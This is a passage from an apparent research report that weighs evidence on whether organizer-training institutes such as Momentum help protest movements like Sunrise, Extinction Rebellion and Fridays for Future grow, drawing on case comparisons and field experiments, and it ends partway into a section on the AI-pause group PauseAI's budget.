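The witnesses aren't independent, since the former volunteer had spoken with Lawrence and quotes the third essay. Both also had alternatives to promote. The former volunteer had joined the Democratic Socialists of America, which he holds up as a model, and Lawrence was building a new membership organization in Lansing, Michigan. The Leading Change Network's *Lessons, explorations, and challenges in structure from the Sunrise Movement* (2022) lists similar problems with volunteers' role in national decisions and with recruiting beyond the core. The network worked with Sunrise on a new structure, but it teaches Marshall Ganz's kind of organizing, so its staff would tend to see a lack of structure. Members who drifted away without a quarrel and hubs that were doing well are largely missing from the record.

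Personal bitterness probably explains little of Lawrence's criticism. Salon (2025) reports that Sunrise endorsed him when he ran for Congress in Michigan.

### The redesign

Sunrise's leaders responded to the complaints with frontloading, one of Momentum's own tools. They began a second round in 2021, this time with input from members. More than 450 members joined feedback sessions and over 100 people took part in public tests of the new DNA, according to Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise General Movement Update December 2021* (2021). The steering team now included three people elected by their peers. A tight budget forced part of the reorganization, according to Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise General Movement Update* (2022), and some staff had to leave. Staff also admitted to a "bad habit" of working with too much urgency and too little rest.

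In December 2022 Sunrise announced a strategy of local organizing across race and class. Varshini Prakash, then its executive director, said the group couldn't rely on its old tactics. Shiney-Ajay, who had led the second frontloading, succeeded her in the fall of 2023, after 95% of the volunteer delegates voted to confirm her. She told The Hill that she would combine national campaigns with local ones. By then Sunrise was campaigning for a Green New Deal in schools, to win something locally and develop leaders. But the former volunteer wrote that December that Sunrise still hadn't elected the volunteer leadership team promised in its 2022 bylaws.

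Sunrise probably trained 35,000 recruits while Aru Shiney-Ajay was its training director, a job she began in 2019. A wiki biography, *Aru Shiney-Ajay*, says it trained them after she became director of the whole organization, but its source is a news story from September 27, 2023, the day Sunrise was due to announce that appointment. SJI Portal Project's *Organizer in the Sunrise Movement* credits her with overseeing the training of "tens of thousands" as training director. If these figures are right, most of those trained didn't stay, because Sunrise had only "thousands" of members in 2024.

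Sunrise Movement's *2025 Impact Report* claims that the group trained more than 6,000 people and added 1,600 members and 40 hubs that year. Sunrise began 2025 with a campaign to make polluters pay for climate disasters, and in October it widened its mission to include resisting what it calls Trump's authoritarianism. Shiney-Ajay told supporters that movements would lose if they "stay siloed in single issues" (Bravender, 2025, *Climate group broadens its scope*). Local hubs had approved the change in September, according to *Sunrise Movement*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, so members seem to have had more say than in 2019. In late 2026, two of the four current campaigns on Sunrise's website concerned immigration enforcement.

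The change of mission fits Momentum's teaching, since it moves Sunrise toward what young people are already angry about. But even with a far more experienced training program, Sunrise started about half as many hubs in all of 2025 as in the three weeks after the Pelosi sit-in.

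## Movements with and without a training institute compared

Supporters of organizer training usually cite the success of Sunrise, but Momentum had ties to at least six other groups that hoped to build national movements. If the training creates movements, several of those groups should also have grown large, and causes without a training institute should have had more trouble drawing large protests.

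### Momentum's other groups

IfNotNow, which wants American Jews to stop supporting Israel's occupation of Palestinian land, held its first protest in July 2014, during the war in Gaza. Momentum was only beginning to train people then, so it helped develop IfNotNow but didn't start it. By late 2016 the group had a base in five cities and more than 80 volunteer trainers. When it planned a national day of protest after Trump's election, 1,200 people registered for the call and 500 joined it, according to an article reprinted by the Center for the Working Poor.

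IfNotNow's biggest protest came during another war. In October 2023, close to 5,000 people rallied in Washington for a ceasefire in Gaza, according to New Lines Magazine's *Jewish Activists Mobilizing Against War Are Finding a New Community*. IfNotNow led the rally with Jewish Voice for Peace, an older group that didn't come out of Momentum. The war brought new supporters to both groups, regardless of how their organizers were trained.

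The immigrant rights group Movimiento Cosecha, formed in 2015 to demand permanent protection for the country's 11 million undocumented immigrants, came closest to mass protest. In April 2017 it had a national team of 27 and about 80 local circles, and many of its members were Momentum graduates, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Meet the organizers behind the next ‘Day Without an Immigrant’ strike*. The strike, on May 1, included protests in 50 cities. Pope-Weidemann, of the British migrants' group Right to Remain, reported the organizers' estimate that as many as 400,000 workers walked out, and that employers fired more than 100 of them. The estimate is doubtful because Cosecha's union partners had at least 400,000 members between them before the strike, so the organizers may have counted people they expected to strike.

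Even if the figure is right, the first Day Without an Immigrant, in 2006, was larger. Half a million people marched in Los Angeles alone, eight years before Momentum's first training. Paul Engler, who helped organize it, told Waging Nonviolence that the largest crowd he and his allies had mobilized before that was about 12,000. He thinks so many more people came because a bill in Congress threatened to criminalize undocumented people and anyone who helped them. Unions, churches and Spanish-language radio hosts spread the call. Something similar happened in February 2017, when workers went on strike before Cosecha's national team was ready.

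Never Again Action is a better sign of what training adds. In June 2019, as Americans argued over whether migrant detention centers were concentration camps, Jewish activists affiliated with Momentum quickly organized a protest outside a center in New Jersey, where police arrested 36 people. The Forward's *American Jews Divided On Israel Are Uniting — In Anti-ICE ‘Never Again’ Protests* reports that thousands then joined the group's email list and 200 people committed to planning similar protests. The group's organizers put these newcomers in touch with people who had run protests before, and an online appeal raised more than $180,000.

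WGBH's *18 activists arrested during citywide march against ICE detention facilities* (2019) reported more than 1,000 marchers in Boston on July 2. The Jewish group behind the march had held 37 demonstrations by late August, according to Religion News Service's *A Jewish movement against ICE takes off* (2019). It had done almost no frontloading, and one organizer told The Forward that they were "trying to build the plane as we fly it". The organizers opposed creating a lasting organization, though the group's later profile on the volunteering site Idealist claims local hubs in more than 50 cities. Its founders had trained but hadn't gone through incubation, and they spread protests faster than most of the groups that had.

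Dissenters launched in January 2020 after years of research and planning, according to the War Resisters League's *Young people are ready to end war*. The League, a long-established pacifist organization, helped build the group. Momentum's role is harder to document, although VICE reported in 2019 that Momentum was training several groups due to launch within a year. Dissenters wants universities to cut ties with weapons manufacturers, but the pandemic closed most campuses two months after the group launched.

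Dissenters was active on 25 campuses by February 2024, according to Sacramento Peace Action's *Dissenters*. Its University of Massachusetts chapter taught canvassing and one-on-one conversation at its meetings and brought in a lawyer to explain the consequences of arrest. In the fall of 2023, police arrested 57 people when the chapter and its allies occupied the chancellor's office. The chancellor met the protesters the next day but issued a statement nothing like the one they wanted, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Inside the youth-led fight for a demilitarized future* (2023). Varshini Prakash's divestment campaign had won at the same university seven years earlier.

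Two more groups, By the People and #AllOfUs, were short-lived. VICE mentions an impeachment campaign, probably By the People, among the projects of Momentum's trainers and advisers. In October 2019, By the People and the Women's March held more than 60 marches to demand Trump's removal. By the People's political director, in Waging Nonviolence's *How a growing movement made impeachment politically feasible* (2019), credits such pressure for the House inquiry. But dozens of members of Congress endorsed impeachment only after the Ukraine scandal broke, so the scandal probably mattered more. #AllOfUs tried to push Democrats to the left. A 2017 ActBlue appeal, *Zack's Momentum End-of-Year Fundraiser*, lists it with Sunrise as one of Momentum's associated organizations, but it never became widely known, and some of its organizers moved on to Justice Democrats.

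| Group | Aim | Largest known size | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| IfNotNow | End American Jewish support for the occupation | Close to 5,000 at a joint rally, 2023 | Active, with revenue of $1.33 million in 2024 |
| Cosecha | Permanent protection for undocumented immigrants | 50 cities and perhaps 400,000 strikers, 2017 | Still campaigning in late 2024 |
| Never Again Action | End immigrant detention and deportation | More than 1,000 at one march, 2019; hubs in over 50 cities | Outlasted its first summer; current size unclear |
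| Dissenters | Cut universities' ties to the arms industry | 25 campuses, 2024 | Active in 2024 |
| By the People | Remove Trump from office | Over 60 marches with partners, 2019 | Lost its purpose after the Senate acquitted Trump in 2020 |
| #AllOfUs | Move the Democratic Party left | Small | Folded |

VICE also links Momentum to Black Visions Collective, a local group in Minneapolis. After a police officer murdered George Floyd there in 2020, protests spread across the country too quickly for any one group to have organized them.

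### How often incubation worked

Including Sunrise, that makes seven groups. One or two of them became mass movements, depending on the definition, but none clearly had both many local groups and very large protests. Sunrise had hundreds of local hubs at its peak, but its Washington protests were small. Cosecha may have brought out hundreds of thousands of people for a day, but it had far fewer local groups.

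One or two successes out of seven is a rate of 14% or 29%. Leaving out IfNotNow, which already existed, and Never Again Action, which skipped incubation, raises the rate to 20% or 40%. There are too few cases to estimate the rate precisely. If the seven were a random sample, a single success would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 60%.

The true rate is probably near the lower end, because a team that trained with Momentum and gave up before launching anything would have left little public trace. Engler's earlier record also suggests that failure is normal. He helped form coalitions for immigrant rights in 2007, for health care in 2009 and against the power of money in politics in 2011, and told supporters that most of his efforts like these "either fell apart or took on a life of their own" (Center for the Working Poor).

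Still, one in seven would be a very good success rate for new activist groups, most of which never hold a protest that gets attention outside their city. A funder could reasonably pay for seven attempts to get one group like Sunrise, particularly at Momentum's prices.

Saavedra and Engler are again trying to start a climate movement, this time with Saul Levin of the Green New Deal Network. Climate Emergency Fund's *Climate Resistance Incubator* describes the project they lead, which will choose, train and coach small teams in the hope that one becomes "the next national climate movement". The training is supposed to include base-building, which Sunrise's founders found missing from their own. If the fund published the full list of teams at the start, anyone could later count how many had failed.

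### Fridays for Future

The largest climate protests of the period came from a movement with no training institute behind it. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Organizers counted more than a million people at Fridays for Future strikes in over 100 countries on March 15, 2019. Their totals for the week of September 20 to 27 ranged from 6 million to 7.6 million.

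Organizers tend to overcount. In New York they reported 250,000 people on September 20, while city officials estimated about 60,000. But even a quarter of the lower worldwide total would be 1.5 million people, a hundred times Sunrise's membership that year.

Schools gave the student strikers much of what a training institute would otherwise provide. Students already see one another every day and know whom others follow, so nobody had to spend months identifying leaders. In Aldon Morris's terms, schools were a ready-made indigenous base.

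The tactic also needed little teaching. A student could read about the strike on Thursday, make a sign and join on Friday, and most strikers ran little risk of arrest. Because the strike was repeated every Friday, newcomers always knew what to do after their first protest, whereas IfNotNow needed team commitments and coaches to give them a next step. Local groups copied the name, the day and the demand that governments listen to scientists. These worked like movement DNA, although no founding team had spent a year designing them.

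Some of the strikers had help from trained people. An established youth climate organization supported the Australian strikes, and by September 2019 adult environmental groups, unions and Sunrise were promoting the American ones. These groups may have caused some of September's growth, but the strikes had already spread around the world by March.

School closures in 2020 exposed the weakness of relying on schools, and turnout never returned to its 2019 level. Sunrise also shrank after the pandemic, so its training didn't clearly make it more durable.

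### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion (XR) is a mixed case, because its founders learned much of Momentum's method without going through incubation. From early 2016 they met under the name Rising Up! for six weekends over two years, mostly in activists' homes. About 20 people came each time, about ten of them regularly. They tried small campaigns that mostly failed, and wrote a 50-page strategy that they eventually cut to seven. In January 2018 Roger Hallam, one of the founders, wanted to launch nationally, but others asked for more time to refine the group's ten principles, and they agreed to go ahead in April. This process, as described in The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion*, a 2024 series by the activist Douglas Rogers, closely resembles the frontloading that Momentum teaches.

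Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion (XR), attended a training that Saavedra ran in 2017. XR's strategy cites Engler and Saavedra, and its ideas about polarization and pillars of support match theirs. Its second principle names "momentum-driven organising" as a way to mobilize 3.5% of the population. Bradbrook called the model "the bible", according to The Ecologist's *How Extinction Rebellion 'reaped a whirlwind'*. Another co-founder recommends the Englers' *This Is an Uprising* in Activist Graduate School's interview *Robin Boardman, Extinction Rebellion*.

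XR's founders drew on other sources too. Hallam says the key text was *Blueprint for Revolution*, whose co-author Srdja Popovic had been a leader of Otpor. Like Sunrise's founders, they borrowed from *Rules for Revolutionaries*. An Australian campaigner told Carvalho and Gardner, in *Extinction Rebellion*, that Bradbrook had asked to use his talk on the climate emergency. Bradbrook attributes much of XR's success to a prayer she made while taking psychedelic drugs in Costa Rica. A careful reader of Popovic and the Englers could have learned most of the same strategy, so XR is stronger evidence that the ideas work than that they need to be taught in person.

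In 2018 XR recruited people mainly through a 50-minute talk on climate science and the history of civil disobedience, with a two-minute pause for listeners to take in their feelings. Hallam and Boardman found that on average 50% of listeners were willing to help organize, 30% to risk arrest and 10% to go to prison. At those rates, finding 1,000 people willing to risk arrest would take about 3,300 listeners, or 100 talks to 33 people each. XR trained recruits to give the talk themselves, so the number of speakers could grow with the audience.

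The rates probably wouldn't hold for a general audience, because most early listeners were dissatisfied members of groups such as Greenpeace and the Green Party. The speakers called them "low-hanging fruit" (The Ecologist). Carvalho and Gardner are less impressed by the early talks and quote a description of the first supporters as "a few anarchists, vegan activists or anti-capitalists".

Sign-ups for XR's launch jumped from 100 to several hundred after the Guardian columnist George Monbiot mentioned the group in October 2018 and Bernie Sanders shared the article. More than 1,000 people came to Parliament Square on October 31. On November 17 protesters occupied five London bridges, and in April 2019 XR held parts of central London for two weeks. Nearly three-quarters of the London participants had been to ten demonstrations or fewer, so by then XR was reaching far beyond its original audience.

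XR was less ready for newcomers than Sunrise had been. A handful of organizers tried to take everyone's contact details while meetings overflowed into the street. But the founders had already scheduled the next large protest for April 15, so they could give every newcomer something to prepare for. Local groups organized their own training over the winter, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance, a network that studies rapid environmental change. Extinction Rebellion UK now also offers a self-paced online course.

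The things XR left out may have hurt it later. Engler told its strategists that their talk didn't cover how the movement would be structured. They also largely ignored Momentum's teaching about working with other kinds of groups, and several established organizations kept their distance. XR had 420 local groups in Britain in June 2021 and 230 in May 2024. Part of this drop may come from removing inactive groups from the list, so the number of active groups in 2021 was probably below 420. XR still spread widely abroad, with 1,165 groups in 79 countries by June 2021.

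### Programs that trained many people without mass protest

The Climate Reality Project, which Al Gore founded, had trained about 20,000 volunteers by 2019, roughly 13 times as many as Momentum. In two or three days, they learn to present climate science and promise to carry out ten "acts of leadership", such as giving a talk or writing to a newspaper. Since 1992, Green Corps has given a few dozen recent graduates a year a paid apprenticeship in organizing, and environmental groups hire many of them afterward. The Sierra Student Coalition, the Sierra Club's youth wing, has taught organizing in weeklong summer courses since the 1990s, usually to a few dozen students at a time.

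None of these programs set off mass protests, but they weren't designed to. Climate Reality, like XR, trained volunteers to give a talk about the climate. XR's speakers asked their listeners to come to London on a particular day and risk arrest. Climate Reality's volunteers could choose among many smaller acts, which suited more people but didn't bring a crowd to one place.

These programs also weaken the simple claim that a lack of trained organizers held the climate movement back, because by 2018 it already had thousands of people with some training. If a lack of trained people did hold it back, the movement was short of people who knew how to stage dramatic protests, or it lacked an occasion to use their skills.

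### When an institute closes

The New Organizing Institute, a progressive training center in Washington, taught many of the Democratic Party's digital organizers after its founding in 2005. Its donors included the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. In February 2015 senior staff asked the board to dismiss the executive director, complaining about his fundraising and management. The institute fired eight senior staff members and several others, and let seven more go soon afterward. In October it announced that it would close and hand some of its work to Wellstone Action, now called re:power.

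A single quarrel ended the New Organizing Institute after ten years, despite its prominent donors, so a movement that depends on one school is taking a risk. The institute's ideas survived in *Rules for Revolutionaries*, which one of its founders, Zack Exley, co-wrote. Other training bodies, such as Highlander, have lasted for generations.

### The cases side by side

In the table, a large protest means tens of thousands of people or more within a few days.

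| Movement or program | Training institute behind it? | Large protests? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise | Yes | Not by itself, despite hundreds of hubs |
| Cosecha | Yes | Probably, for one day |
| IfNotNow | Yes | No, about 5,000 at most |
| Never Again Action | Founders trained, no incubation | No |
| Dissenters | Probably | No |
| By the People | Probably | Unclear, over 60 marches with partners |
| Immigrant marches of 2006 | No | Yes, over a million |
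| Fridays for Future | No | Yes, millions |
| Extinction Rebellion | Partly, through one course and several books | Borderline, thousands for two weeks |
| Climate Reality, Green Corps, Sierra Student Coalition | They are training programs | No |

Movements can evidently hold large protests without an institute, and having one doesn't guarantee large protests. The protests that were certainly large had no institute. They shared a widely felt grievance, a network that already connected the people who felt it, and a simple action people could take. Institutes may matter more for smaller actions that need discipline, like Sunrise's sit-in, and for keeping people involved afterward.

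The three climate movements aren't independent cases. XR occupied the bridges four days after Sunrise's sit-in, while the school strikes were spreading, and Thunberg spoke at XR's launch. The Rapid Transition Alliance credits the strikes with making the public more open to XR. The movements had very different amounts of training but grew within months of one another, so something they shared, such as the October 2018 climate report, probably explains the timing better than training does.

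The choice of cases also distorts the comparison. The table includes Fridays for Future because it became famous, but omits the many untrained groups that stayed tiny. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 groups start without an institute and five grow large, while seven start with an institute and one grows large. Most large movements would then have had no institute, even though groups with one succeeded nearly 30 times as often.

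Any gap between movements with and without a training institute would partly reflect the kind of founders who apply to institutes. A fairer test would compare founding teams that got a place at an institute with similar teams that just missed one. If Ayni's online design lab fills up, the teams that applied a few days too late would be a good comparison group.

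## Statistical studies and field experiments on organizers and training

Several researchers have avoided the bias of studying only famous movements by including failed ones or running experiments. Most studied organizers, friendships or ways of asking people to take part, and few studied training.

### Where the 1960 sit-ins began

On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. Within two months, students had held sit-ins in every southern state except Mississippi. Aldon Morris credited existing organizations, above all the churches linked by the SCLC, while other sociologists thought the wave was mostly spontaneous. Both sides relied on evidence from cities that had sit-ins, such as Nashville, so they couldn't tell whether cities without sit-ins had similar organizations.

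The sociologists Andrews and Biggs, in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006), compared 334 southern cities that had at least 10,000 residents, including at least 1,000 Black residents. Sit-ins began in 66 of them by April 14, 1960. They estimated each city's chance of having its first sit-in on a given day, accounting for local organizations, the number of Black college students, how harsh the state was and recent events in other cities.

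The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), by far the strongest civil rights organization, had branches in 206 of the cities, but the size of its membership made no discernible difference. The much smaller Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) had the most experience with sit-ins. In the 12 cities with CORE chapters, the chance of a sit-in on any given day was almost three times as high. The chance was about twice as high in the 15 cities where the NAACP had a separate college chapter. Affiliates of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) seemed to have nearly as large an effect, though that result could be due to chance. Andrews and Biggs concluded that a cadre of activists mattered, rather than a large membership.

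The daily chances are small, so the last column of the table shows the cumulative chance over the whole period (64 days, excluding Sundays), assuming the daily chance stayed constant. In fact, the daily chance rose and fell as the protests spread, so that column is only a rough guide.

| City | Chance of a first sit-in on a given day | Chance over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Typical city, with only an NAACP branch | 0.22% | 13% |
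| The same city with an SCLC affiliate | 0.43% | 24% |
| With an NAACP college chapter | 0.48% | 27% |
| With a CORE chapter | 0.64% | 34% |
| With 425 Black college students instead of 16 | 1.97% | 72% |

Students mattered more to the sit-ins than any organization did. A city in the Deep South was about an eighth as likely as a similar city elsewhere to have its first sit-in on a given day. Sit-ins were also rarer where many Black residents were unemployed or worked as servants and laborers, who had less freedom to protest or to support protesters.

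News of sit-ins elsewhere had as large an effect as a CORE chapter. When a sit-in began in one city, the chance of a sit-in nearly tripled for the next three days in cities where the first city's newspaper circulated. In Atlanta, Lonnie King read about Greensboro in a Black newspaper, showed the article to a fellow student, Julian Bond, and asked whether it should happen there too. The two went on to lead the city's sit-ins. Andrews and Biggs found little sign that friendships between cities spread the protests. For instance, a sit-in at one college didn't clearly make sit-ins more likely at other colleges in its sports league.

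The study does not measure training, but its historical evidence suggests that a few trained people can lead many untrained ones. John Lewis, who attended James Lawson's workshop in Nashville, recalled that 90% to 95% of the people who came to the church the week before the first sit-in had no training in nonviolence. In Tallahassee, two sisters had helped start a CORE chapter four months before the Greensboro sit-in, and it had only 18 dues-paying members. After one of CORE's two field organizers phoned and encouraged them to begin, they held the city's first sit-in on February 13.

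A local civil rights organization was neither necessary nor sufficient for sit-ins. Six cities without one had sit-ins, and ten cities with SCLC affiliates did not. One of those ten was New Orleans, where a threat of expulsion deterred students at Dillard University.

The CORE result depends on 12 cities, and CORE chapters may have formed where students were already eager to protest. Andrews and Biggs couldn't tell whether these groups started protests on their own or made their cities quicker to copy others. They studied only where and when sit-ins began. Outside organizers usually arrived after a city's first protest, and Gordon Carey, a CORE organizer, later said that "we were not leaders; we were followers". Andrews and Biggs think such organizers were vital for keeping the protests going, which is close to what Momentum calls absorption, but they didn't measure this.

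The results don't fully support either theory of protest. Piven and Cloward were right that a big membership organization does little to start protests. But the results for CORE and college chapters are evidence against their claim that organizers don't create protest. Among cities with similar numbers of students and similar repression, those with a small group of committed activists were more likely to have sit-ins.

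### Volunteers and money in the Sierra Club

Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010), in *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*, asked why some local Sierra Club groups did much better than others. The club had 750,000 members in 2003, in 343 local groups and 62 larger chapters. These all shared a name, goals and a structure, so differences between them had to come from their leaders, their money or their surroundings. The team interviewed 368 local leaders by phone (a 91% response rate), surveyed 1,624 members of the elected committees that run the groups and chapters, and used the club's financial and membership records. The published results cover about 200 of the groups and none of the chapters.

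The typical group had 1,091 members, but only 27 of them ever took part in its activities. Four were "core activists", who gave the club at least five hours a week. The group received $924 a year from the rest of the club and raised another $1,629 itself.

The team measured how well a group did by its public recognition, the number of people taking part, and how much committee members thought volunteering had improved their own skills. The group's chair rated public recognition, meaning whether officials, reporters and the public came to the group for its views. Committee members rated their improvement on a five-point scale.

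| Factor | Public recognition | People taking part | Leaders' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly local politics | Clearly higher | No link | No link |
| Money from the rest of the club | If anything, lower | If anything, lower | No link |
| Money raised locally | No link | Higher | No link |
| Core activists | Higher, through the group's activities | Clearly higher | No link |
| Committee working as a team | No link | Higher | Higher |
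| Training programs attended | Not examined | Not examined | Higher |

Groups with twice as many core activists had roughly 20% to 40% more participants, or 5 to 11 more people for the typical group, depending on which other factors the analysis included. Having more members on paper helped mainly because larger groups had more core activists. Local politics, membership and outside money together explained 13% of the differences in public recognition, and adding what the leaders did raised this to 48%.

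This looks like strong evidence for the organizer explanation over the money explanation, and it agrees with Ganz's view that outside grants can make a group complacent. But $924 wouldn't pay a full-time organizer for a month, so the study can't show what a group might do with enough money to hire one. The club's chapters could also choose how much to give each group, and some may have given more to struggling groups.

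Cause and effect are also hard to separate because the data come from a single year. Andrews and colleagues admit that a group with more participants has more people who could become core activists. They answer that people usually join through hikes and other activities, which committed volunteers have to organize first. That is plausible for a new group, but in a 30-year-old group the numbers of participants and core activists probably affect each other. The chairs also supplied both numbers, so a chair who overestimated one may have overestimated the other.

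The study comes closer than the sit-in research to testing training, because committee members reported how many training programs they had attended in the past five years. Those who had attended more thought their skills had improved more, but the difference between none and three programs was modest, about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Enthusiastic volunteers may simply have attended more programs, and people who have spent time on training have a reason to believe it helped.

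The team also scored each group on a mix of activities, including training, retreats, social events and welcoming new members. Groups that did more of these had more public recognition, partly because they also ran more public campaigns. They didn't clearly have more participants, and their leaders reported no greater gain in skills. Because the score combines these activities, it's impossible to say what training contributed, but the result gives little support to the idea that workshops bring in more participants.

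Han, Andrews and colleagues used the same 2003 survey in *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, so their study adds detail but little independent support. They found that the club's 226 local bodies had more political presence where their leaders were more skilled and committed. Lisa Renstrom, a former club president, said in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes Civic Associations Work* that the decision to find and train grassroots leaders was "a monumental shift" and was still producing results. She had helped with the research project, and she didn't compare groups that got the extra training with groups that didn't.

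### Comparing strong and weak chapters

The political scientist Hahrie Han, who worked on both Sierra Club papers, looked more closely at a few chapters of two national organizations for her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. One organization worked on health and the other on the environment, and she disguised their names. In each, she picked pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities with similar members, but one chapter in each pair was better at getting people involved.

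In an interview with the politics site Good Authority, Han described "lone wolves" as a third type alongside mobilizers and organizers. Lone wolves rely on information such as legal briefs and comments on proposed rules. The most active chapters combined organizing and mobilizing.

The pairing rules out some rival explanations, such as one chapter working in a friendlier town. But Han chose the chapters knowing which were stronger, as Ganz did with the farm-worker unions, so both risked finding good organizing wherever there was success. Because the chapters' names are secret, other researchers can't easily check the pairs. The stronger chapters may also have been lucky in attracting better volunteers, who then had time to teach others.

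Han found the same combination in Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. By her count, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighborhood teams, and 2.2 million people volunteered in all, about 73 for each leader. She credits the recruiting and training of those leaders. The campaign also had an incumbent president on the ballot, far more money than any protest group and a fixed end date, all of which make volunteers easier to recruit.

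### Who goes through with it

Because the organizers of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in Mississippi, kept the application forms, the sociologist Doug McAdam could compare 720 people who went with 241 who had applied but didn't show up. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants.

All 961 applicants had cared enough to apply, so interest in the cause probably explains less of the difference than it would among the general public. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) studied Nicaragua Exchange, part of the US peace movement on Central America in the 1980s. It also found that personal ties matter in dangerous activism, but it raised doubts about McAdam's claims that people with fewer commitments at home and at work are more likely to take part and that belonging to organizations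 has an effect of its own.

Institutes could use residential courses or shared houses, like those of Sunrise's volunteers, to turn strangers into friends who would be embarrassed to let one another down. On McAdam's evidence, these friendships may do more than the training itself to get people to a risky protest. However, his finding about earlier civil rights work makes institutes' successes harder to interpret, since many of Momentum's trainees were already experienced activists.

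### Experiments on how to ask

Experiments can establish the direction of cause and effect because researchers assign treatments at random. Magee (2020) collects several in *Experiments in Advocacy*. In one, published by Han in 2009, four research assistants memorized two appeals for clean water and tried them on 166 pedestrians in a large city. The standard appeal gave facts about pollution, and the other added a story about a lake near the speaker's childhood home. Among those who heard the story, 68% donated, compared with 49% of those who heard only the facts. Because the sample was small, the true gap could be anything from a few percentage points to more than 30.

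Ganz and Momentum teach personal storytelling among other skills, and the assistants learned to do it well enough from a script. This supports the content of the training, and it also suggests that a volunteer can learn parts of it in an afternoon.

Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, tested whether people do more when an organization treats them like friends. She ran three experiments with a health care reform group. In the first, the group emailed its 3,750 members asking them to sign a pledge. By Magee's account, 3.7% of those who got a standard message signed, compared with 8.9% when the message mentioned their past contact with the group and 11.0% when it repeated their own words from an earlier survey. If the three sets of members were equal in size, about 46, 111 and 138 people signed.

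In the second experiment, new members who got an email mentioning that they were new were three times as likely to recruit others, according to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*. In the third, callers invited people who had attended one event to another. Some callers first asked how the last event had gone and what it had meant to the person.

Accounts of the third experiment differ. Magee reports that 1.4% of the people who got an ordinary call came to the next event, compared with 11.0% of those who were also asked about the last one. Commons Library gives 12.5% and 42%. They may be counting different people. For example, Magee may count everyone on the call list, and Commons Library only those who were reached or who said they would come. If so, the lower figures are safer to rely on, because the kind of call may have affected who stayed on the line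 or agreed to come. In both accounts, attendance was at least three times as high among people who were also asked about the last event.

Han's experiments are the best experimental evidence that an organizer's habits bring people to meetings, and those habits can be taught. But the participants already belonged to the organization or had been to one of its events, so they had some interest to begin with. The experiments don't show that anyone can create that interest in strangers. Han also didn't compare trained callers with untrained ones.

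Experiments with strangers show smaller effects relative to what people would have done anyway. In *Reaching across the aisle*, Page and Ruebeck (2023) ran online experiments with 25,000 Americans. Some Democrats could email Congress about climate change and have their invitation to do the same shown to up to ten strangers. Among participants who believed that humans are causing climate change, seeing an invitation made liberals 5.8 percentage points more likely to email, a rise of 23%, and conservatives 2.1 points more likely, a rise of 25% from a much lower base. The 5.8-point gain among liberals is close to the 7 points that Han got by quoting members' own words, though emailing Congress takes longer than signing a pledge.

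The senders needed no training for this. But at that rate, ten invitations to liberals bring in about 0.6 extra people. If every newcomer also invited ten people, the chain would add about 1.4 people per original sender before dying out. Individual messages don't produce self-sustaining growth unless each newcomer invites many more people or is more persuasive.

Page and Ruebeck also found that Democrats were 3 points more likely to email when their example could influence others than when others would learn of it only after choosing for themselves. Being able to recruit people is itself a small reason to act. This fits how Momentum's method and Sunrise give newcomers something to organize early on.

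A message that wins people over to a cause can also make them less likely to act on it. In a study of more than 100,000 people that Magee describes, the political scientists Adam Levine and Reuben Kline emailed some of them about climate change's threat to their health or their food supply. The emails increased support for environmental policies but cut the number of people who signed a petition by 13% and 15%. Levine and Kline think fear of personal loss makes people less willing to give time or money to others. After such a campaign, a poll would show growing support for the policies even as the movement found it harder to recruit.

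Stated intentions, including the enthusiasm graduates express on the last day of a training, are also an unreliable guide to action. In *Efficacy and Action*, Anspach and Draguljic (2025) asked people whether they would donate to, volunteer for or sign a petition by an advocacy organization, then gave them the chance to do so. Far more said they would help than did. Messages about what the individual, or people like them, could achieve raised people's confidence more than messages about what the organization could do, and in some cases this led to actual support.

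In *Activating Change*, correcting the beliefs of people who underestimated others led more of them to sign a petition, but had no effect on how many gave money or watched a video about ways to help. When people could choose among the three actions, fewer took each one. An organizer who wants a crowd in one place would do better to offer a single action.

### No test of an institute

None of these studies tests whether a training institute makes a movement larger. At most, they support separate steps of the argument that it does. In the Sierra Club survey, training was weakly associated with skills, and committed volunteers were associated with turnout. Han's experiments show that some of what trainers teach raises participation. But nobody followed the same people from a course to the meetings they organized afterward, so the size of the overall effect is unknown. If training adds only a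 little skill, as the Sierra Club figures suggest, its effect on turnout could be too small to notice.

A direct test of incubation would need more movements than there are. Suppose one in seven incubated groups takes off, as in Momentum's record, and one in 50 would have done so without help. To have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference, an institute would need at least 150 founding teams and would have to turn away half of them at random. Momentum worked with about seven in its first decade.

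Local groups are easier to study, but they vary widely in size. The Sierra Club's 343 groups averaged 37 participants, and many had far more or far fewer. If the club had offered training to a random half of these groups, it could have reliably detected an effect only if the training added about ten participants to the average group. A movement with 30 local groups could reliably detect only a near doubling of participation. Counting participants before and after the training would help, since each group could then be compared with its own past.

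An institute could learn more by studying individual trainees. When a course has more suitable applicants than places, the institute could choose among them by lottery, then ask everyone in the draw a year later how many people they had brought to a meeting and how many of those had come back. Comparing those who got a place with those who didn't would show how the course affected its participants, though it would not measure any benefit that comes from training a whole founding team together.

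## AI pause groups since 2023: budgets, training and turnout

PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt development of the most powerful general-purpose AI. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on the chat platform Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, yet its largest protest had drawn about 300 people. Its leaders blamed a lack of money. Organizer training was also scarce, but PauseAI had begun to provide its own.

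### Small budgets

PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, or about $200,000 a year. Volunteers did most of the work until the end of 2025. Maxime Fournes, who had spent two years building the French branch without pay, then took over the organization and began to assemble a small paid team.

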